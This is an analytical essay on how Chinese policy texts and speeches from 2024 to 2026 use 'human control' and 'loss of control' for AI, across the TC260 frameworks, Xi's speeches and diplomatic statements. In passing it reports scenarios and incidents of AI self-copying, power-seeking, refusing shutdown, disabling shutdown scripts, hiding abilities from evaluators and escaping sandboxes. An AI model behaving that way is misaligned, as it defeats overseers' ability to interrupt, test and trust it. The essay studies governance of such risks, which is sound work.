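The *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), from National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), sorts 26 risks into two equal groups. "Inherent" risks come from the technology itself, such as opaque algorithms and poisoned training data. The others arise when people apply AI, and they range from phishing to changes in the social order. The last risk in the second group is "AI becoming uncontrollable in the future". The framework describes it in a single sentence, as the possibility of AI obtaining outside resources by itself, copying itself, becoming self-aware, seeking power and trying to take control from humans.

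The Straits Times describes this as the first explicit scenario of future loss of control in a Chinese safety framework. China's 2022 paper on autonomous weapons described machines that nobody could stop, but it did not suggest they might seek power. The official English version of the framework says "there is a risk" of all this, while the Chinese text more cautiously uses 不排除 ("do not rule out").

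The framework lists the scenario under "ethical risks", next to social discrimination and changing views on employment and fertility. This is an odd place for it, because software that copies itself is more a technical failure than an ethical one. The State Council similarly mentioned "robot alienation" in a section on laws and ethics in 2017. Perhaps the drafters saw machine takeover as a distant question about humanity's future, and such questions usually went under ethics.

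A table at the end of the framework matches each risk with technical countermeasures. The only one listed for uncontrollable AI is that AI systems in key sectors, such as government departments and critical infrastructure, should have efficient emergency controls. This would help a power company shut down a faulty system, but it probably would not apply to a laboratory whose unreleased model copied itself to another server.

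The table also lists broader governance measures for all 13 application risks together, one of which is more relevant. TC260 wants the authorities to register AI systems whose computing and reasoning abilities pass a certain threshold, and to require safety protections from design to maintenance. Such a threshold suits a concern about very capable systems better than a concern about fraud, since a small model can write a convincing phishing email.

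### Control wordings in the 2024 framework

The phrase "always under human control" does not appear beside the scenario. The closest wording is in the advice to organisations that use AI in key sectors, which says they should supervise the AI's behaviour and ensure that AI products and services "remain subject to human control". They should also avoid relying completely on AI for decisions, and be able to switch quickly to human or traditional methods after an accident.

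TC260 wrote the framework to implement the 2023 Initiative, which made human control a task for developers. The framework kept two of their other tasks, making AI explainable and predictable and ensuring that data is accurate, as technical measures for algorithms and training data. But it assigned human control to users such as hospitals and ministries, who have little power over how a model behaves when developers release it.

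The older formula is also incomplete in the framework's opening principles, which call for AI to be "safe, reliable, equitable, and transparent" but omit "controllable". The formula's three qualities appear together only in the advice that users in key sectors audit the "safety, reliability, and controllability" of their systems. The framework describes AI escaping control more clearly than any earlier Chinese policy text, but it makes little use of either official wording about control.

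They did use "loss of control" for a more ordinary danger, warning under real-world risks that improper use or outside attacks could make AI systems in transport, finance or energy malfunction, shut down or go out of control. A self-driving car might swerve off the road because a hacker tampered with its software, without seeking power over anyone. Tsinghua CISS found in 2025 that Chinese literature had no established definition of 失控 ("loss of control") for AI. In its glossary, the word generally means that a thing stops working according to rules or human wishes, or that people lose the ability to operate and manage it. Both the car and the power-seeking model could meet this description.

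### The September 2025 revision

TC260 published version 2.0 of the framework on 15 September 2025 with CNCERT-CC, the national computer emergency response centre. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) reports that the drafters revised the framework because AI had advanced "beyond expectation". Their examples were models that reason well and small, freely available models that almost anyone can run.

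The new version of the scenario begins with a sudden "leap" in AI's intelligence, after which the AI acquires resources, copies itself and competes with humans for control. The added leap makes the problem harder to manage. If AI's abilities grow gradually, developers can test each model and adjust their safeguards for the next one. After a leap, earlier tests may no longer describe the system, and safeguards will help only if they are already in place and strong enough.

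The drafters also added the principle of "trustworthy application, preventing loss of control" (可信应用、防范失控), which an appendix on trustworthy AI explains. According to Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, the appendix puts human control first, with a system at critical stages that lets people keep "final decision-making authority". For extreme situations, the framework also proposes "circuit breakers", which stop a system automatically once it crosses a set limit, and "one-click control", which lets a person stop it. Both fit the scenario much more closely than the emergency controls of 2024, although neither would stop copies that the AI had already made elsewhere.

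Two commentaries connect the new principle with the official wordings. According to Jiang, Hong Yanqing, a cybersecurity professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, explained that the principle is meant to keep AI's evolution safe, reliable and controllable, guard against runaway risks that threaten human survival, and keep AI firmly under human control. Hong's explanation therefore combines both official wordings, or close versions of them, with loss of control in the strict sense. An interpretation on the regulator's website explained the principle in similar terms and, according to The Straits Times, referred to "AI breaking loose".

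Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, wrote the other commentary on the regulator's website. In Wang's view, the framework's core objective had moved from preventing risks in general to ensuring that the technology stays under human control. Wang said the framework was meant to protect humanity's long-term survival as well as national security and social stability, which were older concerns of the party.

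The commentaries are not official definitions, and academics can be more dramatic than regulators. But the regulator published at least one of them on its own site, so it evidently did not object to readers associating human control with human survival.

### Misuse in the 2025 framework

Version 2.0 also uses "loss of control" to describe misuse. It warns of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" for nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, because terrorists could learn from AI how to make them. The AI would be doing what its users asked, and the loss of control would be over dangerous knowledge. Counting every instance of the phrase as evidence of concern about rogue AI would therefore overstate that concern.

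The drafters also created a category of "derivative" risks (衍生), for the wider effects of AI on society. According to Jiang, it includes falling demand for labour, heavy use of electricity and water, and emotional dependence on chatbots. The power-seeking scenario also belongs to this category. Version 1.0 had only two categories of risk, inherent and application, although Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* attributes the same three to it.

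In 2025 the regulator's experts classed AI escaping control as a "secondary" risk, along with unemployment, rather than an "inherent" one, even though the failure might seem to lie in the AI itself. The classification is useful for reading later Chinese texts, including Xi's 2026 speech, where the official English translation of 衍生 is "secondary".

### The frameworks' authors and legal force

Neither framework is legally binding. *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework* (Mark, 2024) calls the first version "non-binding yet helpful guidance". According to Geopolitechs, the regulator's announcement of version 2.0 describes it as a "technical document". Geopolitechs calls the first version a "toolbox" rather than a new hard law.

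Sheehan and Singer report that the internet regulator guided the framework project, and that the second version's acknowledgements name influential technical organisations close to the government, leading laboratories, and companies including Alibaba and Huawei. They compare the framework with voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, but expect China to turn its version into binding standards much faster.

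In January 2025, four months after the first version of the framework, TC260 released a draft list of the standards needed to carry it out. Standards for labelling AI-generated content were in force by October. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, the committee invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks. The framework grades risks by a system's level of intelligence, the nature of its application and the scale of its use.

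The order of events suggests that the government gave priority to labelling, which helps people recognise AI-generated content and is also a way to control information. Sheehan and Singer write that control over politically sensitive content has been the main motive for China's binding AI rules, and they do not expect this to change. They also note that AI that escaped human control would escape the party's control. The party therefore has its own reason to worry about AI escaping human control, even if it worries more about politically sensitive content.

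### The April 2025 Politburo session

Xi led another Politburo study session on AI on 25 April 2025, between the two frameworks. Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, gave the lecture. According to the official account, Xi said that AI brought unprecedented opportunities as well as unprecedented risks and challenges. He wanted officials to quickly complete laws, policies, application rules and ethical guidelines, and to build systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. The aim was to ensure that AI is "safe, reliable and controllable".

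This is the 2018 form of the older formula, in which AI itself should be controllable. Xi said more about measures than he had in 2018 but no more about the danger, and those measures could address misuse as well as loss of control. The account of the session contains neither "always under human control" nor 失控 ("loss of control").

As in 2018, Xi treated independence from foreign suppliers as a separate point, this time calling for AI hardware and basic software that are 自主可控 ("independently controllable"). During a visit to Shanghai the same month, according to a readout in Geopolitechs (2025), he asked for more "safe and reliable" AI products, a phrase that leaves out "controllable".

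The session was domestic and far more authoritative than anything from TC260, but Xi was no more specific about loss of control than China's diplomats were.

### The diplomatic texts

The World AI Conference, an annual event in Shanghai that also hosts a high-level meeting on governance, issued the Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance on 4 July 2024, two months before the first domestic safety framework. The declaration calls for the development and use of AI while ensuring its safety, reliability, controllability and fairness, the same four qualities as in the 2023 Initiative. Its section on safety starts with data security and privacy, then covers hacking, disinformation, and the use of AI by terrorists and organised criminals. It also proposes using AI to manage the risks of AI, as long as humans make the decisions and supervise. This is a form of human control, but a much more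 limited one than the Initiative's demand that all AI always be under human control.

China presented the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All at the UN in September 2024, the same month as the first framework. The plan mostly offers developing countries infrastructure, training and other help. One of its goals is to make AI safe, reliable and controllable through shared risk assessments and standards that take account of developing countries' interests. It mentions technical and ethical risks but does not describe any in which AI escapes control.

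The Shanghai conference released the Global AI Governance Action Plan, the most substantial of the three, on 26 July 2025. Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses control words only in the preamble. One sentence has the usual four qualities, and the next lists "security and controllability" among six principles, which also include openness and respect for sovereignty. The English versions differ on what should be controllable. In Xinhua's it is AI, while in the Geopolitechs translation it is AI's development, as in the 2017 plan.

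Safety governance is the tenth of the plan's 13 points. The drafters call for:

- timely assessment of risks, with measures to prevent and respond to them;
- management of AI by category and level of risk, backed by testing;
- sharing of information about threats, and emergency response;
- better protection of data;
- research to make AI more explainable, transparent and safe;
- traceable AI services, to prevent misuse and abuse.

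The only failures this point mentions, apart from threats to data, are misuse and abuse. Neither English translation contains "loss of control" or any other natural translation of 失控.

Two senior officials spoke at the conference that day. Premier Li Qiang said that AI should be "harnessed and controlled by humanity" however the technology evolves, according to the readout in Geopolitechs. His wording is close in meaning to the newer formula but does not repeat it. It also applies to future AI, although Li referred only to "risks and challenges" in general.

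The other was Ma Zhaoxu, the vice foreign minister. The English text of *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs* (Ma, 2025) mentions control once, saying that the Action Plan promotes AI while ensuring its "safety and controllability". Ma repeated the 2023 Initiative's warning about "unpredictable risks" but left out its sentence on human control, as the foreign ministry's summary had in 2023.

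| Text | Older formula | Human control | Loss of control | Main risks nearby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai Declaration, July 2024 | Yes, with fairness | Human decisions and supervision, when AI manages AI risks | No | Data leaks, hacking, disinformation, terrorism |
| Framework 1.0, September 2024 | Only in advice to key users | "Subject to human control", in the same advice | Yes, as a future scenario and as malfunction | Resource-seeking, self-copying, power-seeking |
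| Capacity-building plan, September 2024 | Yes | No | No | Technical and ethical risks |
| Politburo session, April 2025 | Yes | No | No | Unspecified |
| Action Plan, July 2025 | Yes, with fairness | No | No | Misuse, abuse, threats to data |
| Li Qiang, July 2025 | No | "Harnessed and controlled by humanity" | No | Unspecified |
| Ma Zhaoxu, July 2025 | "Safety and controllability" | No | No | "Unpredictable risks" |
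| Framework 2.0, September 2025 | In Hong's commentary | Final human authority; also in both commentaries | Yes, in a principle | Sudden leap, power-seeking, weapons knowledge |

### Why the diplomats left out the scenario

The Action Plan adopts the governance measures of the first framework, which TC260 had published ten months earlier, but leaves out its scenario. The plan's tenth point looks like a summary of those measures. Both texts include management by category and risk level, a traceability system for AI services, stronger data protection, research on explainability, and the sharing of threat information along with emergency response. Ignorance is therefore not a plausible reason for the omission, since the plan's drafters almost certainly had the framework in front of them or worked alongside people who had helped develop it.

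The subject was also discussed openly in Shanghai. The evening before the Action Plan came out, Andrew Yao and other scientists released a "Shanghai Consensus" on deceptive AI, which calls for internationally agreed red lines for AI development. The next day, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton asked in a keynote speech at the conference how people could survive without being overtaken by the systems they create. Geopolitechs describes both events and the Action Plan in the same article. The conference's hosts gave Hinton a keynote but did not include the concern in a text for governments.

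One explanation is that the texts had different audiences and authors. Sheehan and Singer conclude that version 2.0 was meant primarily for Chinese standards bodies, ministries and developers. They note that TC260 released it during China's own cybersecurity week, rather than at the UN General Assembly a week later. At the UN meetings, China introduced an initiative about spreading the use of AI. Ma thanked "all countries" for contributing to the Action Plan, so other governments may have influenced its wording. Many of them wanted computing power and training, and the plan contains far more on those subjects than on safety.

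These texts divide more clearly into technical and political documents than into domestic and foreign ones. Technical documents have to list risks one by one, while political documents need a phrase that everyone can repeat. Both frameworks came with official English translations, and the first was meant to build consensus "among governments" as well as companies and individuals. The Politburo session was entirely domestic, yet Xi did not mention loss of control there.

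The other explanation is that China's diplomats used "controllable" to mean that governments can regulate how people use AI. The Action Plan gives this some support. It is specific about other concerns, naming misuse, abuse, bias, privacy and even AI's water consumption, but it omits the 2023 Initiative's sentence on human control. The foreign ministry had not abandoned that idea, since it wrote in April 2025 that weapon systems must be under human control. One could conclude that by 2025 the ministry associated human control mostly with weapons and controllability with good regulation.

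The plan's other omissions weaken that argument. It does not mention terrorists, whom the Initiative had named, or the danger that AI might help people make biological and chemical weapons, which was in the first framework. Leaving out terrorists does not imply that China had stopped caring about terrorism. The drafters seem to have left out frightening scenarios of every kind, so the absence of rogue AI is weak evidence of what they understood by "controllable".

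Chinese officials had also spoken about human control to more receptive audiences. Wu Zhaohui did so at the 2023 British summit on advanced AI, and Li Qiang did so in general terms on the day the Action Plan came out. Differences in audience and type of document therefore explain most of the gap. Priorities probably differed too, because diplomats seeking support from developing countries had more reason to talk about access to AI than about its worst risks. The diplomatic texts of these two years are still poor evidence for the loss-of-control reading, since none of them links "controllable" to AI that resists its operators.

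### The formula in the 2026 framework

In TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published in September 2026, the regulator's experts use the newer formula alongside language on loss of control. Under the principle of preventing loss of control, they first call for stronger measures against AI agents whose behaviour goes out of control (智能体行为失控). The next sentence ends with 确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下, "ensure that AI is always under human control". That sentence repeats Xi's July 2026 speech almost word for word, and its list of monitoring, warning and emergency response comes from the Politburo session of April 2025.

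By then loss of control was also a present concern. TC260 cites industry reports of models that refused to stop when users told them to, and that altered or disabled the shutdown script. It also cites reports of models that hid their abilities from evaluators, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores. TC260 says such behaviour makes it harder for people to control, interrupt and reliably test AI. It classes this behaviour as an inherent risk of models, alongside false outputs, but still classes AI escaping human control altogether as a secondary risk.

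Even here, the formula immediately follows a call to prevent "abuse and malicious use" (滥用恶用), so the sentence also covers misuse. But the drafters took a sentence that Xi had addressed to foreign governments and placed it under loss of control. They probably would not have done so if they thought "human control" in diplomacy meant only the regulation of users. Because Chinese officials copy Xi's sentences into many kinds of documents, this placement is better evidence of how the regulator understood the phrase than of what Xi meant.

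## 2026: Xi Jinping's Shanghai speech and the statements that followed

Xi gave a speech in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, at the opening of the World AI Conference. TC260 copied the speech's sentence on human control into its 2026 framework. Xi used both official wordings in the speech, and near the end he also asked for better measures against loss of control (失控). Rebecca Arcesati, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, calls this his first known mention of that risk for AI specifically.

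These expressions appear in three passages, each of which supports a somewhat different reading of "control". Xi and Chinese regulators had already used most of this vocabulary in the previous six months, for technology in general and for AI agents.

### "Technology out of control" in January

The Politburo held a study session on "future industries" on 30 January. In *Forward-Looking Planning and Development of Future Industries*, Xi (2026) named the fields China should concentrate on: quantum technology, biomanufacturing, hydrogen and fusion energy, brain-computer interfaces, sixth-generation mobile networks and "embodied intelligence" (AI that operates robots and other machines).

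In the last of five points, Xi called for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. He wanted officials to prepare for "new types of risk" such as 技术失控、伦理失范、数据滥用 (technology going out of control, the breakdown of ethical norms and the abuse of data). Xi listed 失控 separately from the abuse of data, so it was not simply another word for misuse. The term also covered technologies other than AI. Xi also listed biomanufacturing, and an engineered microbe that spread beyond its factory would be technology out of control.

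The public did not see this passage for four months. The official summary, which appears in Chinese and English in CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026), replaces the three risks with an instruction to "guard against related risks". Its drafters evidently did not think loss of control was the main news of the session. The party journal *Qiushi* scheduled the speech for its issue of 1 June, according to CGTN (2026). From then on, officials drafting technology policy could quote Xi on loss of control (失控).

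Xi had already grouped monitoring, warning and emergency response together when he spoke about AI in April 2025, but he did not say which danger they were for. In January 2026 he mentioned them just before technology going out of control, and in July he mentioned them just before abuse and human control. He therefore recommended the same systems against quite different dangers.

### The May guidelines on AI agents

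Chinese regulators were more specific on 8 May, when the Cyberspace Administration of China and two other government bodies issued guidelines on AI agents. These are systems that can perceive, remember, decide and act with some independence. An agent could, for example, book and pay for a flight that a chatbot might only recommend.

The guidelines begin with the principle of 安全可控 ("secure and controllable"). The regulators then set a minimum standard for agents of 安全、可靠、可信 ("safe, reliable and trustworthy"), according to the bilingual text from the newsletter Sinocism. This standard replaces "controllable" in the older formula with "trustworthy", probably because the preceding phrase already includes "controllable".

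The most detailed provision on control concerns decisions. According to the full translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026), the regulators want clear boundaries between:

- decisions that only the user may make;
- decisions that an agent may make with the user's authorisation;
- decisions that an agent may make by itself.

An agent must not exceed its authorisation, and users keep the right to know about its autonomous decisions and have the final say over them. For example, an agent that manages stock for a small shop might reorder paper by itself, ask before spending more than a set amount, and leave the choice of a new supplier to the owner.

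The controller is therefore the user, as in the 2021 ethical norms, and the user controls the agent's behaviour. A final say is less useful once the agent has acted. If it has already sent the money, the owner can only try to get it back. The regulators partly allow for this by asking for tools that can detect, intervene in, block and recover from "non-compliant" behaviour. Recovery deals with damage the system has already done, which the right to suspend a system in the 2021 norms did not cover.

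"Non-compliant" is a broad term, because the regulators also want agents to respect "mainstream societal values" and not to spread harmful ones. It would cover an agent that emptied its owner's bank account and one that repeated a forbidden political opinion, so the same tools could help to control both machines and information.

The guidelines do list "loss of operational control" under "intrinsic security", along with data poisoning, privacy leaks, tampering with algorithms and system vulnerabilities. They cover misuse, such as automated attacks, fraud and false information, two items later under risks derived from applications. The Cyberspace Administration of China's own explanation, *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), includes 行为失控 ("behavioural loss of control") among the risks of agents. TC260 used almost the same term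 in its framework four months later.

This loss of control is much more ordinary than the takeover scenario in the 2024 framework. Most of the other listed items are weaknesses an attacker could exploit, and the regulators do not describe an agent that seeks power or resists shutdown. Still, they distinguish loss of control, which they treat as a fault in the system, from misuse by people.

Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese experts consider the more dramatic scenarios unrealistic because they assume an agent with unlimited resources and permissions. People can limit an agent's computing power, cap its spending, restrict its access or shut it down. These precautions work only if the agent cannot get around them, and The Straits Times reports two cases in 2026 in which limits on access failed. In July, "escaped" OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In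 August, the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K3 model bypassed a sandbox, a closed testing environment, at Britain's AI Security Institute.

### The science conference of 8 July

Nine days before the Shanghai speech, Xi spoke in Beijing at a joint meeting of China's science academies and its main association of scientists, which also included the national science awards. Hubei Daily (2026) printed the full text. In the last of his six points, on ethics and safety, Xi said that AI and other frontier technologies were developing and spreading faster, and that their "double-edged sword" effect was increasingly apparent.

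Xi wanted science and technology as a whole to be 安全可控. He asked for risk assessment, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and for better protection of key sites and facilities. He also wanted China to be deeply involved in global technology governance and have more influence over international rules. Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) describes a shift in his tone on AI from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong".

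Xi did not use the word 失控 ("loss of control") in this speech to Chinese scientists, but he used it the following week in front of foreign leaders. This reversed the pattern of 2024 and 2025, when Chinese technical documents described AI escaping control and diplomatic texts left it out. The change makes it harder to dismiss loss of control as a purely domestic concern, though Xi may also have wanted to reassure the foreign leaders and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, who was in the audience.

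### Three passages on control in the Shanghai speech

Xi opened with a series of questions for humanity. The official English version gives the first as "How to get along with thinking machines?" The Chinese is closer to "When machines begin to think, how should humans live with them?" He then made four observations, on development, security, civilisation and governance, discussed China's policies, and closed with an appeal.

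| Passage | Wording | What Xi mentions alongside | Reading it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second observation | 安全可控 and 始终处于人类控制之下 | Inherent and secondary risks, early warning, abuse and malicious use | Control of use at first sight, but compatible with both |
| China's own policies | 安全、可靠、可控 | Laws, policies, application rules, ethical guidelines | Control of use |
| Closing appeal | 防范失控 | The speed of technical progress | Loss of control |

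#### Human control and abuse

In the second observation, "always under human control" comes directly after 防范滥用恶用, "prevent abuse and malicious use". This is the best evidence in the speech for the control-of-use reading, in which AI is under human control when criminals and hostile states cannot exploit it. Misuse is the only specific failure mentioned in the sentence, and human control follows as if it were the result of preventing misuse.

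The rest of the sentence makes this reading too narrow, because in both the English and the Chinese, human control is more than the absence of misuse. Xi starts with "inherent and secondary risks" of every kind, then calls for laws and regulations, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The English version inserts "in order to" after this list, so preventing abuse and ensuring human control become two separate purposes of these measures. The Chinese has no such connection, only a series of short phrases separated by commas, the last of which begins with 确保 ("ensure"). In official Chinese, such a final phrase usually gives the result of everything before it. Human control would then depend on handling the inherent and secondary risks as well as on preventing abuse.

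Xi's sentence covers both inherent and secondary risks, so the distinction does not show which danger he had in mind. The May guidelines class operational loss of control as an inherent risk, while the 2025 safety framework classes AI that seeks power as a secondary risk, together with unemployment. Xi's sentence therefore includes AI escaping control under either classification, along with data leaks and lost jobs. The English version is slightly more cautious than the original, since it refers to risks that AI "may trigger", while the Chinese, 引发的, has no "may".

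Xi also said in this passage that AI should become "a trusted tool for humanity" (人类的可信工具). The verb "become" (成为) suggests that AI does not yet fit this description. Since a tool does what its user wants, the phrase could imply that the main danger is a bad user, but it could equally imply that an AI system pursuing its own aims would no longer be a tool. The phrase also fits oddly with Xi's opening question about how to live with AI, since people do not usually ask that about tools.

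Xi ended his observation on keeping AI under human control by opposing both "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and placing one country's security above that of others. Chinese officials often complain in similar terms about American restrictions on technology exports. Xi was therefore also arguing that governments should not use security as a reason to keep AI from other countries.

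#### The older formula and the horse

Xi used the full older formula, "safe, reliable and controllable", only when describing China's own policies. He said China was continually improving its laws, policies, application rules and ethical guidelines to ensure that AI met this standard. He had asked for the same four kinds of rules in April 2025. All four are instructions to people and organisations, so the passage favours the control-of-use reading. Rules can also require developers to build systems that they can stop, but Xi did not mention this.

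Xi also called AI a 千里马, a legendary horse that can run a thousand *li* (about 500 kilometres) in a day, and said it should run both fast and steadily. In 2023, China's UN ambassador had compared AI to a wild horse that might slip its reins. In Xi's comparison, the horse is valuable, and it is controlled so that it can run at full speed without stumbling. This fits a government that wants rapid development and sees control as a condition for it.

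#### The sentence on loss of control

The closing appeal is the strongest evidence for the loss-of-control reading. In the official English version, it says that AI is "advancing at a staggering speed", so countries must develop it for good, make oversight "precise and effective" and "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

The Chinese text connects speed and danger more closely. Xi used the construction 越是……越要 ("the more…, the more we must") to say that the faster AI advances, the more promptly countries must improve their measures against loss of control. He also listed these measures separately from regulation, which suggests that he did not consider preventing loss of control the same as regulating AI.

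The simplest explanation is that Xi meant an AI system that people can no longer control, because the passage is about the technology and does not mention abuse. But 失控 has a broad meaning, and Xi did not say who or what might lose control of what. The word could also refer to misuse, which gets worse as AI improves too, because a better model can help a criminal write better malware.

Xi also talked about getting the 尺度 of regulation exactly right, which the English version translates as "precise and effective" oversight. The word means a measure or yardstick, and it implies that governments can regulate too much as well as too little, which is lost in the translation. Xi called for stronger safeguards as AI speeds up, without suggesting that anyone should slow it down.

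#### What Xi left open

Xi named only general means of control. He did not mention a shutdown mechanism, tests before release or special rules for the most capable models, and he did not say whether developers, users or governments should exercise human control. In his first observation he encouraged open-source AI, which makes control harder in one respect, because developers cannot switch off copies that other people have downloaded.

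Chinese developers reply that open models help people defend themselves. According to The Straits Times, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.AI, to analyse the July intrusion after more tightly restricted American models proved less useful. The newspaper also notes that others can modify and redistribute such models with little oversight. This may make a loss of control harder to prevent, even if open models also make it easier to investigate.

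### How Chinese officials restated the speech

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published an English summary, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), on the day of the speech. It contains both official wordings and nearly all of the sentence on abuse and human control, but leaves out the "trusted tool", the horse and the closing sentence on loss of control.

The ministry may have omitted the sentence on loss of control to save space, since it cut the whole paragraph around it, including a classical quotation. But it kept the next paragraph, in which Xi offers to work with all parties. In 2023, the ministry's summary of the Global AI Governance Initiative omitted the sentence on human control. By 2026 the ministry apparently considered human control important enough to include, but still treated mentioning loss of control as optional.

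Sun Xiaobo, the ministry's coordinator for AI affairs, gave a longer restatement at a UN-backed meeting in Xi'an on 21 August. In *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development* (Sun, 2026), he went through Xi's four observations in order. On the second, he quoted Xi as saying that countries should take inherent and secondary risks seriously and ensure that AI is always under human control.

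Sun then gave an example, which Xi had not done. He said AI safety had caused worry worldwide that year and that some models "are said to have the capability to attack critical infrastructure". He wanted countries to work together to "prevent abuses and malicious use". Like Xi, he used the older formula for China's own rules, citing its measures on generative AI, the safety framework and work on new legislation.

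On its own, Sun's mention of a model able to attack a power grid could refer to a person using it as a weapon or to the model acting without permission. His next sentence points to the first reading, because it is about abuse, which implies a human user. He did not use the phrase "loss of control" or mention the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face the month before, although they would have been an obvious example of AI escaping control.

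Sun's remarks are the most direct official explanation of Xi's sentence on human control, and they support the control-of-use reading. They call for some caution, though, because Sun was speaking at a meeting about development, spent most of his speech on sharing the benefits of AI, and gave one example rather than a definition. He also left out what Xi said about loss of control, so his remarks are better evidence of what the foreign ministry wanted to emphasise than of everything Xi meant.

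Three weeks later, another senior official made a similar point about infrastructure. The Straits Times reports that on 13 September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned that advanced American models endanger China's most important computer networks, naming Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. A Chinese operator would have little say over how these foreign models behave, so "human control" here would mostly mean defending against the people who direct them.

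### The reply to calls for a slowdown

On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. Two days later, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded at a press briefing that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. According to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026), Guo called for open and inclusive AI development "for good and for all". Xinhua's report quotes neither of the official phrases on control.

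Guo's answer could mean that Beijing considers warnings about runaway AI exaggerated, or it could be aimed at American companies whose warnings, in Beijing's view, serve to hold China back. The second explanation better fits the words "confrontation" and "vicious competition", which describe rivalry between countries and firms rather than beliefs about AI. According to a Straits Times headline, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times attacked Anthropic's proposal as a "Cold War" tactic.

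This answer is consistent with the Shanghai speech. Xi wanted safeguards to keep pace with the technology, which a government can want while rejecting a slowdown. But Guo had an easy opportunity to say that China shared the concern about human control and, at least in Xinhua's account, did not do so.

In describing the American concern, Xinhua attributed the call for a slowdown to "mounting fears of misuse". The Straits Times reported the same day that Anthropic researchers had warned that powerful models could escape human control and even cause human extinction. Readers who relied on Xinhua would have learned only about the danger from people misusing AI.

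In the same month, TC260 placed Xi's sentence on human control under the heading of preventing loss of control. Within about four weeks, China's senior AI diplomat had explained the sentence in terms of misuse, while experts under the internet regulator had connected it with agents that go out of control. Diplomats have to answer foreign governments and companies, and a warning about runaway AI would have helped the Americans who were asking for a slowdown. The regulator's experts have to tell developers what to test and fix.

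### Texts for other governments

China used the Shanghai conference to launch the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body based in the city. Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that the organisation is outside the UN system and that its founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia. Xi presented it mainly as a response to developing countries' calls for help with AI.

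According to the foreign ministry's summary, the visiting leaders praised China's commitment to principles including "safety and security, and controllability". The ministry was paraphrasing several speeches, so the summary is weak evidence that the leaders chose the word "controllability" themselves. It does show that Beijing wanted to present the older formula as accepted by its partners.

According to MLex's *China AI summit chair's statement backs global AI cooperation* (2026), the conference's official statement asks countries to strengthen safeguards for frontier models, the most capable AI systems. Xi had not singled these out. This focus is consistent with concern about AI escaping control, but it could also reflect concern about hacking, since these models are also the most useful to hackers.

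On the same day, the Cyberspace Administration of China and other organisations proposed an international initiative on AI agents. CADE's *China proposes global cooperation initiative for AI agents* (2026) describes it as a non-binding proposal for common standards that would let agents from different countries and companies identify each other and work together. The initiative also calls for safeguards in the design, deployment and operation of agents, including cybersecurity measures, ethical requirements and protection of human dignity.

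Shared identification would help with control by letting investigators find out whose agent had caused an accident. Connecting agents across borders also creates new problems. If a Chinese company's agent negotiates with a Brazilian company's agent and the two make a damaging deal, each user may have the final say over one agent but not over the outcome. According to Johanna Costigan in DigiChina, the initiative has a section on respecting diverse governance models, which implies that countries may differ on how much an agent should decide by itself.

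Texts that China negotiates with a wider group of governments are less likely to use its vocabulary. A week after the Shanghai speech, China hosted an AI forum in Chengdu for APEC, a group of Pacific economies that includes the United States. APEC (2026) described the aim as AI that is "secure, responsible and inclusive". "Responsible" normally describes how people behave, and it does not specify whether anyone can stop an AI system.

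The Straits Times reported that AI was also due to feature prominently in US-China talks later in September. The two countries' 2024 statement on human control covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A similar statement about AI in general would raise the questions that Xi's speech leaves open, including whether "control" covers American export restrictions, open models or the pace of development.

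## How analysts read the formulas, and what evidence supports them

Analysts who think Chinese officials are worried about runaway AI mostly cite speeches and safety frameworks, while those who think "control" means regulating how people use AI mostly cite laws and tests. Few hold only one of these views, and some researchers provide evidence for both.

### Analysts who see concern about runaway AI

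In September 2026, shortly before talks between the United States and China, Reuters reported in The Straits Times that the Chinese authorities regard the possibility of AI escaping human control as "serious enough to plan for". Reuters cites the safety frameworks of 2024 and 2025, the May 2026 guidelines on AI agents and Xi's Shanghai speech.

The frameworks and the guidelines do name loss of control, but Reuters is less convincing about the speech. It writes that "the concern" had reached China's highest-level political messaging, citing Xi's call for AI to remain always under human control. Xi said this directly after calling for the prevention of abuse. His closing appeal would have been better evidence because he named loss of control there, but Reuters does not quote it.

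Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, wrote that China had begun to talk "more concretely about catastrophic risks from frontier AI". They pointed to the China AI Safety and Development Association, which China launched in February 2025 and describes as its counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries.

Carnegie's Sheehan and Singer also quote Hong Yanqing, the cybersecurity professor who explained the 2025 framework. Hong wrote that it had brought existential risks "into policy considerations", and his two examples were people using AI to develop weapons of mass destruction and AI developing uncontrollable behaviour. So even the phrase "existential risk" covers misuse here. Sheehan and Singer think Beijing "may be giving real weight" to safety language that had been mostly symbolic, but still cares more about development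 than about risk.

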